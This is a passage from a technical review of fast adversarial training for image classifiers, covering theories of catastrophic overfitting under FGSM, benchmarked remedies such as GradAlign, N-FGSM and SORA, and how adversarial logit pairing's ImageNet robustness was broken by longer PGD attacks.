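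"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" reports a ResNet-18 run in which gradient alignment was about 0.85 at the start of training and fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch in which catastrophic overfitting occurred. The paper also proves that a one-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters starts with an alignment of at least 0.5, and close to 1 when the perturbation budget is small. FGSM is therefore a good attack early in training and becomes a poor one later.

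"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" examines a convolutional network with one layer and four filters, trained at a budget of 10/255. It collapsed in the same way as the ResNet, so the failure doesn't require a deep network or many weights. One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

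The filter disturbs the gradient through the ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Only image patches with a positive filter output contribute to the gradient. On a clean image, the filter's output was mostly negative. A little random noise made nearly half the outputs positive, so mostly different patches determined the gradient. Suppose, for example, that 2 of 100 equally weighted patches are active without noise, and that 50 are active with it, including the first 2. The cosine between the two gradients is then 2/√(2 × 50), or 0.2.

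Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. He et al. found a first-layer channel whose removal destroyed a collapsed network's accuracy on FGSM images, but this shows only how the network handled FGSM images, not how it had lost its robustness to PGD. Pan restored the pre-collapse values of the groups of weights that had changed most, but this raised accuracy under ten-step PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. The damage in a ResNet therefore seems to be spread over many weights.

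Two findings suggest that falling gradient alignment helps cause the collapse and is not just another sign of it. In *SORA*'s measurements, alignment began to drop at about batch 3,775, slightly before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD at about batch 3,825. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, a penalty that keeps the gradients aligned prevented the collapse. Poor alignment is thus the best-supported immediate cause, but it does not explain why training makes the loss function more curved.

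### Patterns in the training images

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the reason in the data. They tried to produce the collapse in settings where it would not normally occur. To every CIFAR-10 image x with label y, they added a faint pattern that depended only on the label:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

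v(y) is a coarse pattern of +1s and −1s, with a different pattern for each class, and β sets its strength. They then ran FGSM training on the altered images and tested the networks with 50-step PGD.

At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training does not collapse on the original images. On the altered images, the outcome depended on the strength of the pattern:

- When the pattern was much weaker than the budget, the network ignored it and was about as robust as without it.
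- When the pattern was much stronger than the budget, the network relied on it and was robust, because the attack could not hide it.
- When the two were about equal, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

In the third case, the pattern is useful but not sufficient. An attacker with a budget of 6/255 can cancel three quarters of a pattern of strength 8/255. The image's own light and dark areas can then mask the rest, so a robust network must also use the object in the picture.

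Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested what the networks had learned using images with the right pattern, no pattern, or another class's pattern. A normally trained network relied entirely on the pattern and had almost zero accuracy when the pattern belonged to another class. A PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the original image. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed at about epoch 8, after which it relied on the pattern alone.

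One possible explanation is that the network takes a shortcut. To be robust, it has to combine easy features with harder ones, which makes the loss more curved. This curvature makes FGSM ineffective, so training no longer pushes the network to be robust, and the network returns to the easy features it would use under ordinary training.

Curvature, measured as the largest eigenvalue of H averaged over 100 training images, rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then leveled off under PGD but kept rising under FGSM, to about 100 times the PGD level. So some increase in curvature is a normal part of robust training, but FGSM training fails to limit it.

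A control experiment supports the idea that combined features contribute to catastrophic overfitting. The researchers removed everything in each image that overlapped with the added patterns, then added the patterns as before. A network could now classify the images robustly from the pattern alone, as long as the pattern was stronger than the budget. When the researchers repeated the earlier combinations of budget and pattern strength, none led to a collapse, and curvature stayed low.

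This is the most direct causal evidence for any of the accounts, because changing one property of the data made the collapse appear or disappear. The researchers repeated the result on other datasets and with a larger network. They also produced the collapse when they limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, so a per-pixel limit is not necessary for it, contrary to what Mehouachi and Jabari's hypothesis suggests.

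But ordinary photographs contain no artificial patterns that match their labels perfectly. For photographs, the main evidence comes from removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images. The table shows accuracy under PGD.

| Training method and budget | Original images | Fine detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 29.2% | 28.4% |

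At a perturbation size of 8/255, removing fine detail from the images prevented catastrophic overfitting and hardly affected PGD training. This agrees with the result for the one-layer network, where the damaging filter amplified fine noise. At 16/255, the same change did not prevent catastrophic overfitting, so fine detail can't be the only kind of feature involved.

Wei and colleagues found the same kind of change in ordinary one-step training. After the collapse, the network had almost entirely stopped using features shared by several classes. Because they compared networks before and after the collapse, this change could as easily be a consequence of the collapse as a cause.

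### A learned trigger

Research on label leaking showed that one-step training can also teach a network to read the label from the perturbation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (April 2026) uses this to explain catastrophic overfitting. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark, or trigger, to some training images and gives them all a chosen label. The network then outputs that label whenever the trigger appears. The paper proposes that FGSM perturbations act as triggers in catastrophic overfitting, because they contain a component that differs from class to class.

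To test this, the researchers kept a running average of the FGSM sign pattern for each class and added a training loss penalty that discouraged new perturbations from resembling their class's average. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, the penalty prevented random-start training from collapsing. It raised final accuracy under 50-step PGD from 0.00% to 21.00% but lowered clean accuracy from 80.80% to 73.34%. The penalty also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100 and with a second one-step method.

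This shows that changing the perturbations can prevent the collapse, but it doesn't necessarily show that the triggers cause it. The penalty acts on the gradient of the loss, so it may also reduce curvature. The formula as written compares signs, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the training code presumably used something smoother. That makes it harder to tell what the penalty changed.

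The paper reports two other similarities to backdoors. Collapsed networks contain some weights far from their layer's average, and penalizing these outliers also prevented the collapse. One epoch of training on clean images restored a collapsed network enough for one-step training to work again, as it can with a backdoored network. The collapse tended to return, evidently because training on clean images removed the network's dependence on FGSM patterns without removing the cause of that dependence.

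Other results suggest that the collapse can happen without a strong trigger. In He and colleagues' test with random labels, both networks had lost their robustness to PGD, but the perturbation usually determined the predicted class only at 16/255, not at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues also found the degenerate minimum in networks trained with predicted labels, a method that rules out label leaking.

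If FGSM has merely become harmless, accuracy on FGSM images should be close to clean accuracy, not well above it as in label leaking. In the backdoor paper's collapsed random-start ResNet-18 networks, FGSM accuracy was above clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 (47.41% against 39.40%) but below it on CIFAR-10 (76.62% against 80.80%). The trigger therefore looks more like something a network may learn once FGSM has stopped producing harmful examples, when a pattern that depends on the label makes the right answer easy to find.

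### Drift in the weights

Pan's explanation starts from his finding that moving in a straight line from the robust running average of the weights to the collapsed weights removes most of the robustness but hardly changes the training loss. He measured 12 lines around the collapse, one every 100 batches, and recomputed the training attack at every point. On the six lines that ended at collapsed weights, robustness dropped most sharply between about 60% and 80% of the way along.

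A gradient step moves the weights only in directions where the training loss has a slope. Pan calls flat directions blind. If the weights move in a blind direction, nothing pushes them back, and random differences between batches can carry them further. In his account, catastrophic overfitting is this kind of drift from a robust region to a non-robust one with nearly the same training loss.

The path is flat only under FGSM, because FGSM finds fewer harmful perturbations as the network loses its robustness. Under a stronger attack, the loss would rise along the same path, so training on that attack would push the weights back. The flat path explains why one-step training doesn't undo the collapse, but it can't explain what caused FGSM to fail, because it is a result of that failure.

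Random drift also doesn't explain Pan's plain FGSM runs well. All three collapsed at almost the same point in training, which suggests a systematic cause, and Pan says that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias. He argues that a running average cancels the drift, but only in methods with extra terms that keep the outputs for clean and adversarial images close together, because his argument assumes the drift has no such bias. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with his own method of this kind collapsed, so chance may matter more in those runs.

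Pan also found a warning sign that measuring once per epoch misses. Over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Robustness to PGD dropped only after that, so the training attack again failed before robustness was lost.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these accounts fit into one sequence. Learning to combine easy and hard features makes the loss more curved. Once the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget, FGSM misses the harmful perturbations, and the training loss no longer penalizes the network for being vulnerable to them. The weights can then move further from the robust region, and the network can return to easier features or learn to use the patterns in FGSM's perturbations to predict labels.

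In this sequence, the need to combine features helps cause the curvature, and poor gradient alignment is the immediate cause of FGSM's failure. The flat training loss and the learned trigger come later, although both may make recovery harder. The step size and the random start affect how much curvature FGSM can tolerate. The evidence is strongest for the middle of the sequence and weakest for its start, because researchers have used only artificial patterns to show that features cause the curvature.

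An experiment could test the sequence by starting many training runs from one saved network, about 500 batches before its collapse. The runs would share the same weights but differ in one respect at a time:

- **Order of the batches.** If random drift causes the collapse, its timing should vary widely between runs. If the features in the data cause it, the runs should collapse at about the same time.
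- **Fine detail in the images.** If combining features drives up the curvature, removing fine detail should slow the fall in gradient alignment at 8/255, whatever the order of the batches.
- **Label used by FGSM.** If the trigger starts the collapse, computing the perturbation from the predicted label should delay it. If the trigger develops later, gradient alignment should fall on schedule.

Repeating He and colleagues' random-label test every few batches would also show whether the network's predictions start to follow the perturbation before or after alignment falls.

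Another comparison, between fixed and random step sizes that give perturbations the same average squared length, would separate the effect of length from that of variety. Running both at several budgets, with many random seeds and no early stopping, would show whether randomness makes training more stable when it doesn't shorten the perturbations.

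## Remedies for catastrophic overfitting and how they have held up

Since 2020, researchers have proposed about twenty ways to keep one-step training from collapsing. Some penalize the loss curvature that makes FGSM fail. Others change the noise, the starting point, the step size or the weights. Most work on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, but far fewer work on other data, in larger networks or with larger perturbations unless they are retuned.

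### Penalties on the loss surface

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned gradient alignment into a penalty, which they call GradAlign. If A(θ) is the network's gradient alignment, the penalty is

$$\Omega(\theta)=1-A(\theta)$$

Training minimizes the usual loss on FGSM examples plus λΩ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because Ω depends only on the directions of the gradients, shrinking the gradients alone does not lower it.

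The penalty slows training because reducing Ω requires the gradient, with respect to the weights, of an expression that already contains gradients with respect to the image. With this "double backpropagation", training took about three times as long as FGSM training.

The table shows accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping. A figure after ± is the standard deviation, shown where it exceeds two points.

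| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% ± 14.0 | 47.3% | 14.3% ± 13.3 |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 47.8% | 29.8% | 47.0% | 31.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 38.3% |

GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting in all four settings, where FGSM training without it ended at about 0% robust accuracy. It also worked on CIFAR-10 at perturbation sizes of 24/255 and 32/255, and over 200 epochs. However, one step still finds weaker perturbations than ten, even with well-aligned gradients, and the gap to ten-step PGD training grows from 2.5 points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to 14 points at 12/255 on SVHN.

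At a perturbation size of 8/255, two-step PGD training is a better choice than GradAlign. It takes about one and a half times as much computation as FGSM training, while GradAlign takes three times as much, and its networks were more robust on both datasets. GradAlign's extra computation is justified only at perturbation sizes where two-step training also collapses.

Under AutoAttack, GradAlign's CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 fell to 44.5%, compared with 42.8% for FGSM training with a random start. Both methods scored two to three points lower than they had under the PGD attack, so there was no sign that GradAlign's advantage came from gradient masking.

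The penalty strength needs tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a λ of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 2.0 at 16/255, and 2.5 on SVHN at 8/255. They chose these values using the test sets, which may have raised the scores slightly. *SORA* found that a wide network trained on CIFAR-100 with λ = 0.2 averaged only 7.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 10.8. On PathMNIST, the best of five values between 0.2 and 1.0 gave 8.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Those values are all below the 2.5 used on SVHN, so a stronger penalty might have worked.

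ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids double backpropagation. It picks two random points a and b within the budget and a third point between them, c = (1 − t)a + tb, with t random between 0 and 1. The penalty is

$$\big|\,L(c)-(1-t)\,L(a)-t\,L(b)\,\big|^2$$

If the loss is linear between a and b, the penalty is zero. Computing the penalty requires only three loss values and no gradients with respect to the image.

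ELLE has been less reliable than GradAlign on CIFAR-10. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, its three runs averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.3, which would be consistent with two runs near 47% and a failed run near 3%. Average accuracy under 50-step PGD was 47.2%, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of the failure.

The best penalty strength also differs between datasets. In *SORA*'s experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD was highest at the weakest setting, 1,000. On PathMNIST it was highest at 16,000, a setting that lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than four points. In wide networks the penalty could reach values around 10²⁰ and cause numerical overflow. A wide network trained this way on CIFAR-100 ended with accuracy below 1%, no better than guessing.

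### Larger noise without clipping

N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues, starts from random noise of up to twice the perturbation budget ε, takes a full FGSM step of size ε, and does not clip the result. It needs no more computation than ordinary FGSM training, but many of its training perturbations lie outside the threat model. Without the limits of the color range, the perturbation of a pixel with a positive gradient would start between −2ε and 2ε and end between −ε and 3ε. It would end outside the budget half the time, and a quarter of the time it would be negative, which means the pixel has moved against the gradient. In tests the attacker must still stay within ε.

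In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM reached 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for GradAlign, and took about a third as long. It also works at larger perturbation budgets. In *SORA*'s experiments, it kept 29.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 16/255, though its clean accuracy fell to 61.2%.

It failed on PathMNIST at 8/255, where accuracy was 18.8% under ten-step PGD and 1.9% under AutoAttack. Halving the FGSM step raised PGD accuracy to 37.1% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results alone would have given no reason to choose the shorter step.

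### Better starting points and step sizes

A random start is easy to generate but uses no information about the image from earlier in training. FGSM-PGI, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead starts from perturbations saved during earlier training. It also penalizes the distance between the network's output at this starting point and its output on the finished adversarial example.

FGSM-PGI has held up well. In the benchmark, it reached 49.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and it was among the best methods on the two harder datasets. Its main drawback is memory use. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training images, it needed 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for FGSM training. Storing one perturbation per image would take nearly 5 GB, so saved perturbations probably explain most of the difference.

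Other methods adjust the step size. ATAS, by Huang and colleagues (2022), keeps a running average vᵢ of the squared length of the gradient for each training image i and sets the step to

$$\alpha_i=\frac{2c\,\varepsilon}{c+\sqrt{v_i}},\qquad c=0.01$$

The aim is to take shorter steps where the loss is steep. An image whose gradient is close to zero gets a step of 2ε, one with a typical gradient length of 0.01 gets a step of ε, and one with a typical length of 0.03 gets a step of ε/2.

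In *SORA*'s experiments on CIFAR-10, ATAS had high clean accuracy but weak robustness at 8/255, and it nearly collapsed at larger budgets. This is probably because ATAS takes shorter steps where the gradient is larger. A large gradient means the loss is steep, but FGSM fails where the loss is curved, so a shorter step is unnecessary where the loss is steep but linear.

### Measuring the bend in the loss

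The method that *SORA* proposes, also called SORA, sets the step size from an estimate of the curvature. Write g for the gradient at the starting point and p for its sign. Along the direction p, a quadratic approximation of the loss is

$$L(x+\alpha p)\approx L(x)+\alpha\,\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\alpha^2\,p^{\top}Hp$$

‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries and gives the slope along p at the start. If the loss bends downward, its maximum is where the slope reaches zero, at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). Computing H would be far too expensive, but the gradient g′ at the end of a step of size α reveals the same information. The slope there is pᵀg′, and if the slope changes at a constant rate, then

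$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

If the slope falls to half its starting value over the step, r is 0.5 and the best step is twice as long. If the slope reverses completely, r is −1 and the best step is half as long.

The backward pass that updates the weights can also produce g′ with almost no extra computation. Because g′ is available too late to use on the current batch, SORA keeps a running average of r and uses it for the next one. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at 2ε. At a budget of 8/255, the cap applies whenever the average r is above about 0.68. If r falls to zero, the maximum step shrinks from 16/255 to about 5/255.

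For each batch, SORA draws a random start within the budget, then moves every pixel value by a random amount between zero and this maximum. Like N-FGSM, it does not clip the result to the budget. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 61.5% (90.6%) | 41.9% (87.3%) | 12.1% (86.9%) | 8.9% (83.9%) |
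| N-FGSM | 66.4% (87.4%) | 48.7% (79.1%) | 37.5% (69.4%) | 29.2% (61.2%) |
| SORA | 66.9% (87.9%) | 48.6% (79.9%) | 37.3% (72.2%) | 27.1% (67.7%) |

SORA and N-FGSM are almost equally robust at perturbation sizes up to 12/255. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SORA's estimated best step was at its cap for nearly the whole run, so the curvature estimate had little effect and SORA was in practice another way of adding noise.

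The estimate matters on PathMNIST, where SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM kept 1.9%. SORA's lead was smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at 18.6% to 15.5%, but its clean accuracy was about eight points higher. N-FGSM did better with a wide network on Tiny-ImageNet, 16.6% to 14.3%.

*SORA* presents its fixed settings as a major advantage, since a method that needs several tuning runs is no longer fast. But the researchers chose two of those settings on PathMNIST, the dataset with the most impressive result. Changing one constant from 0.02 to 0.05 on PathMNIST cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 19.9%. The ImageNet-100 results are better evidence that the settings work on other datasets, because the researchers did not tune on ImageNet-100.

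### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan leaves the attack alone and repairs the network after a collapse begins. During training, the program maintains a running average of the weights:

$$\bar w\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

This average changes slowly. If a collapse takes 75 batches, as in Pan's plain FGSM run, the weights from those batches make up only about 4% of the average when the collapse ends. After one more epoch, weights from during and after the collapse make up about 20%.

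At the end of each epoch, the program attacks the current network with ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy under this attack is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program resets the weights to their running average. It waits at least three epochs between resets and resets the weights at most five times.

The threshold comes from earlier runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, but in the first bad epoch of every collapse it fell at least 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, and the final network had 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 8, the same run ended at 50.6%.

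Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, ending at about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the other two averaged 50.7%. With it, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%.

This is weaker evidence for the reset than it first appears. Three of the four protected runs never triggered a reset, including one whose unprotected counterpart had collapsed. Pan notes that even adding measurements to the code changes the random numbers and therefore which runs collapse, so that run may have survived by chance. The main comparison contains only one clear rescue. Pan also calculates that seeing no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

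In a control run, resetting the weights at a fixed epoch, without any detection, also saved the network that had needed rescuing, and it finished at 50.0%. The reset itself therefore helped, but choosing the right epoch required knowing when the collapse would come.

The reset fails for plain FGSM training. It gave 38.3% accuracy, about the same as choosing the best checkpoint without resets. The running average also loses its robustness, so there are no robust weights to restore. With no limit on resets, the program reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs.

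On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Pan's method reached 27.2% and 20.5%, slightly above PGD training. None of these runs triggered a reset, so the results are due to the underlying method with retuned penalties. At the penalty strength used for CIFAR-10, a network trained on CIFAR-100 had only 11.2% accuracy.

### One test for twenty methods

Most of these methods were first tested on different networks and schedules, so their published scores are hard to compare. Pan and Yao's benchmark uses the same network and schedule for every method within each dataset. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations above two points. NuAT is an earlier method that penalizes differences between clean and adversarial outputs, and LIET is a 2025 method that removes label information during training.

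| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 | Minutes, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 | 476 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% ± 3.3 | 10.2% | 49 | 255 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 | 191 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 44 | 187 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 | 599 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 | 136 |
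| FGSM, random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 21.4% ± 2.2 | 16.3% | 32 | 135 |
| ELLE | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 21.2% ± 2.4 | 18.8% | 49 | 321 |

LIET and FGSM-PGI come within about half a point of PGD training on all three datasets and take roughly 40% as long. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. However, only LIET beat PGD training with weight averaging, and only on Tiny-ImageNet, by 0.1 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Pan and Yao also helped design LIET, so an independent replication would be useful.

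GradAlign's published results hold up, but other fast methods have since overtaken it. In 2020 it was 2.5 points behind PGD training on CIFAR-10, and the benchmark showed the same gap. It now ranks tenth among the fast methods on that dataset, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than PGD training and was less robust. Its designers had hoped that later work would avoid double backpropagation, and several methods that need less compute now perform as well or better.

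ELLE has fallen further short of its original claims. *SORA* describes ELLE as designed to prevent collapse even at large budgets and over long training schedules, but it was the least stable method in the CIFAR-10 comparison at the standard budget.

The benchmark does not include SORA. In the SORA paper's tests, it performed about as well as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, which would put it two points behind FGSM-PGI and LIET, but the paper did not compare it with either. The paper's claim that SORA consistently matches or surpasses the best fast methods also conflicts with one of its tables. On one CIFAR-10 network, NuAT reached 45.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and SORA reached 43.8%, although NuAT collapsed on several other networks.

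The table also understates how often training collapses, because weight averaging and checkpoint selection can give a collapsed run a respectable score. Pan used the published training curves to identify 11 CIFAR-10 runs and 9 CIFAR-100 runs in which the current weights had collapsed. In 7 of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs, the averaged weights stayed robust until the end of training.

### When to trust one-step training

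The evidence that these remedies work is strongest for small images at budgets up to 8/255, when the method has avoided catastrophic overfitting in several full-length runs on the same data and network. It is much weaker at larger budgets, which Pan and Yao did not test. N-FGSM failed on PathMNIST even at 8/255, so remedies need to be checked again on each new dataset. Changing only the network can also change the result. In *SORA*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, FGSM training with a random start reached 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on one 18-layer network, but averaged 14.2% on a closely related one, with a standard deviation of 20.0.

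The time saved is also limited. LIET takes 43 minutes on CIFAR-10 and PGD training takes 117, so three LIET runs take longer than one PGD run. If a one-step method needs two extra runs for tuning or to replace failed runs, it no longer saves time.

The most useful check during training is accuracy on held-out images under a PGD attack of at least ten steps, measured with both the current and the averaged weights. On CIFAR-10, attacking 1,000 images once per epoch adds about 10% to the computation of one-step training. Three steps are too few, because accuracy under a three-step attack rose during Pan's collapse.

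A collapse can start and finish between two such checks. *SORA* therefore proposes measuring the cosine between the gradient used to build the attack and the gradient at the resulting adversarial example. Training already computes almost everything needed, so the program can do this for every batch. A sudden drop toward zero means the loss has started to curve within the length of the training step, and the program can save the weights or switch to PGD before robustness disappears.

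The cosine between a network's training attack and a PGD attack can also expose a bad checkpoint. One of Pan's collapsed networks had 43.2% validation accuracy under ten-step PGD but 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its cosine was only 0.06, which would have ruled out that checkpoint.

The trained network still needs to be tested with AutoAttack. In the benchmark, SSAT, a 2021 method by Kim, Lee and Lee, scored 52.4% on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD, about three points above FGSM training with a random start. Under AutoAttack it scored 38.3%, nearly five points below that baseline.

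The final test also needs images that were not used to choose the checkpoint. The validation check failed to detect the collapse in one of Pan's runs, where the network had 59.2% validation accuracy under ten-step PGD and a healthy cosine of 0.85. On the test set, its accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan thinks the network had memorized the validation data, which is hard to explain because training did not use those images. The only visible warning was its clean accuracy of 92.6%, about 13 points higher than the healthy networks'.

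## Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing trains on multi-step attacks, so it avoids the main weakness of one-step training, but its published robustness did not hold up either. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed the method for ImageNet and reported 27.9% accuracy under multi-step white-box attacks, where earlier defenses misclassified about 99% of images. Later that year, a longer attack of the same kind cut the accuracy of a network that Kannan et al. had released to 0.6%.

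### The pairing loss

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give an adversarial image the correct label. Logit pairing also teaches it to give the clean and adversarial versions of an image similar logits, or raw class scores. For a batch of m images, the training program minimizes

$$J(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

J is the usual adversarial training loss for the batch, z(x) is the list of logits for image x, and x̃ᵢ is the adversarial version of xᵢ. The number λ sets the strength of the pairing penalty.

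Kannan and colleagues illustrated the idea with a picture of a cat, which an attack alters until the network classifies it as a dog. Adversarial training teaches the network to classify the altered picture as a cat again, but doesn't connect that picture to the original. They hoped that pairing would make this connection and lead the network to rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the cat's ears.

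However, a network can also lower the pairing penalty without becoming more robust. If it halves all its logits, the squared distances fall to a quarter of their former size, but the order of the classes stays the same for every image, so every adversarial example still works. The loss J counteracts this because it decreases as the score for the correct class rises, so the result depends on the balance between the two terms.

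For PGD adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues had used only adversarial images. Kannan and colleagues instead used batches that were half clean and half adversarial, as in the earlier one-step training on ImageNet. They found that these mixed batches worked better and helped to preserve accuracy on clean images.

Kannan and colleagues also trained and tested with targeted attacks, which push an image toward a chosen wrong class instead of away from the correct one. Athalye and colleagues had recommended targeted attacks for tests on ImageNet, because many of its 1,000 classes are nearly alike and confusing two similar breeds of dog is a minor error.

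### Pairing without an attack

Kannan and colleagues applied the pairing penalty to clean images to measure what it contributes by itself. This method, clean logit pairing, penalizes the distance between the logits of two images picked at random, which usually belong to different classes. To their surprise, it seemed to make networks quite robust. They guessed that the penalty was keeping the logits small and the network less confident, so they also tried logit squeezing, which penalizes the size of the logits directly.

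The two penalties are closely related. If z and z′ are the logits of two images drawn independently, and z̄ is the average over all images, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z-z'\|_2^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|z-\bar z\|_2^2$$

because the cross terms average to zero. Clean logit pairing therefore pulls the logits of every image toward a common average, and logit squeezing pulls them toward zero. Neither penalty compares an image with a perturbed copy of itself, so neither gives the network a direct reason to resist perturbations.

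Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing take almost no extra computation, since they need no attack during training. Kannan and colleagues hoped such methods would lead to effective defenses that were "essentially free". They combined both methods with random noise on the training images. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, logit squeezing had 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training on mixed batches and about 25% for noise alone. On SVHN at a budget of 12/255, clean logit pairing had 39.1% accuracy and mixed-batch training had 44.4%.

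### The ImageNet claim

For the main experiment, Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet for about six days on 53 processors. The table shows their results for perturbations of up to 16/255. Each figure is the lowest accuracy under any of the targeted attacks they tried.

| Training method | White-box attacks | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | not reported |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 47.1% |
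| One-step training by Kurakin and colleagues | 1.5% | not reported |
| PGD training on mixed batches | 3.9% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 46.7% |

With pairing, a larger network, ResNet-101, reached 30.2% accuracy under white-box attacks and about 72% clean accuracy. Pairing also seemed to work better than other ways of making a network less confident. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give every wrong class a small probability, left ResNet-101 with 1.6% accuracy under attack.

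On smaller datasets, pairing raised white-box accuracy by only about three points, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. The much larger gain on ImageNet, 24 points, was a reason to look closely at both the baseline and the attacks.

The ImageNet attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel value by no more than 20/255. But the budget allows changes of up to 16/255 in each direction, a range of 32/255. If an attack starts at a random point in this range and needs to reach one end of it, 37.5% of the pixel values start too far away to get there in 10 steps, even if every step goes in the right direction.

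Kannan and colleagues wrote that their defenses were not yet good enough to secure a real system and that someone might develop attacks against them. They did not claim to have proved that the defenses were robust.

### More steps

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. The network was a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, according to the test's code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*.

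Engstrom and colleagues began with the released evaluation program, which ran PGD for 20 steps by default. Raising this to 100 steps significantly reduced the network's accuracy. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping earlier if it no longer made progress.

With random target classes and a budget of 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's chosen class. Under an untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%. An ordinary network also had about 0% accuracy at this budget, so pairing had made the attack slower but no less successful.

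This break is within the stated threat model. The attacker had the same budget and white-box access that Kannan and colleagues assumed, and the main difference was the number of steps.

Engstrom and colleagues list 1.5% in their comparison table as the earlier result for PGD adversarial training. In the original table, that figure belongs to Kurakin and colleagues' one-step network, and PGD training on mixed batches is listed at 3.9%.

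### Three suspected causes

Engstrom and colleagues suggested three reasons for the failure. One is that the method trains on clean images. The min-max objective uses only the worst perturbation of each image, but they describe the objective of adversarial logit pairing as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(z(x),\,z(x+\delta^*)\big)\big]$$

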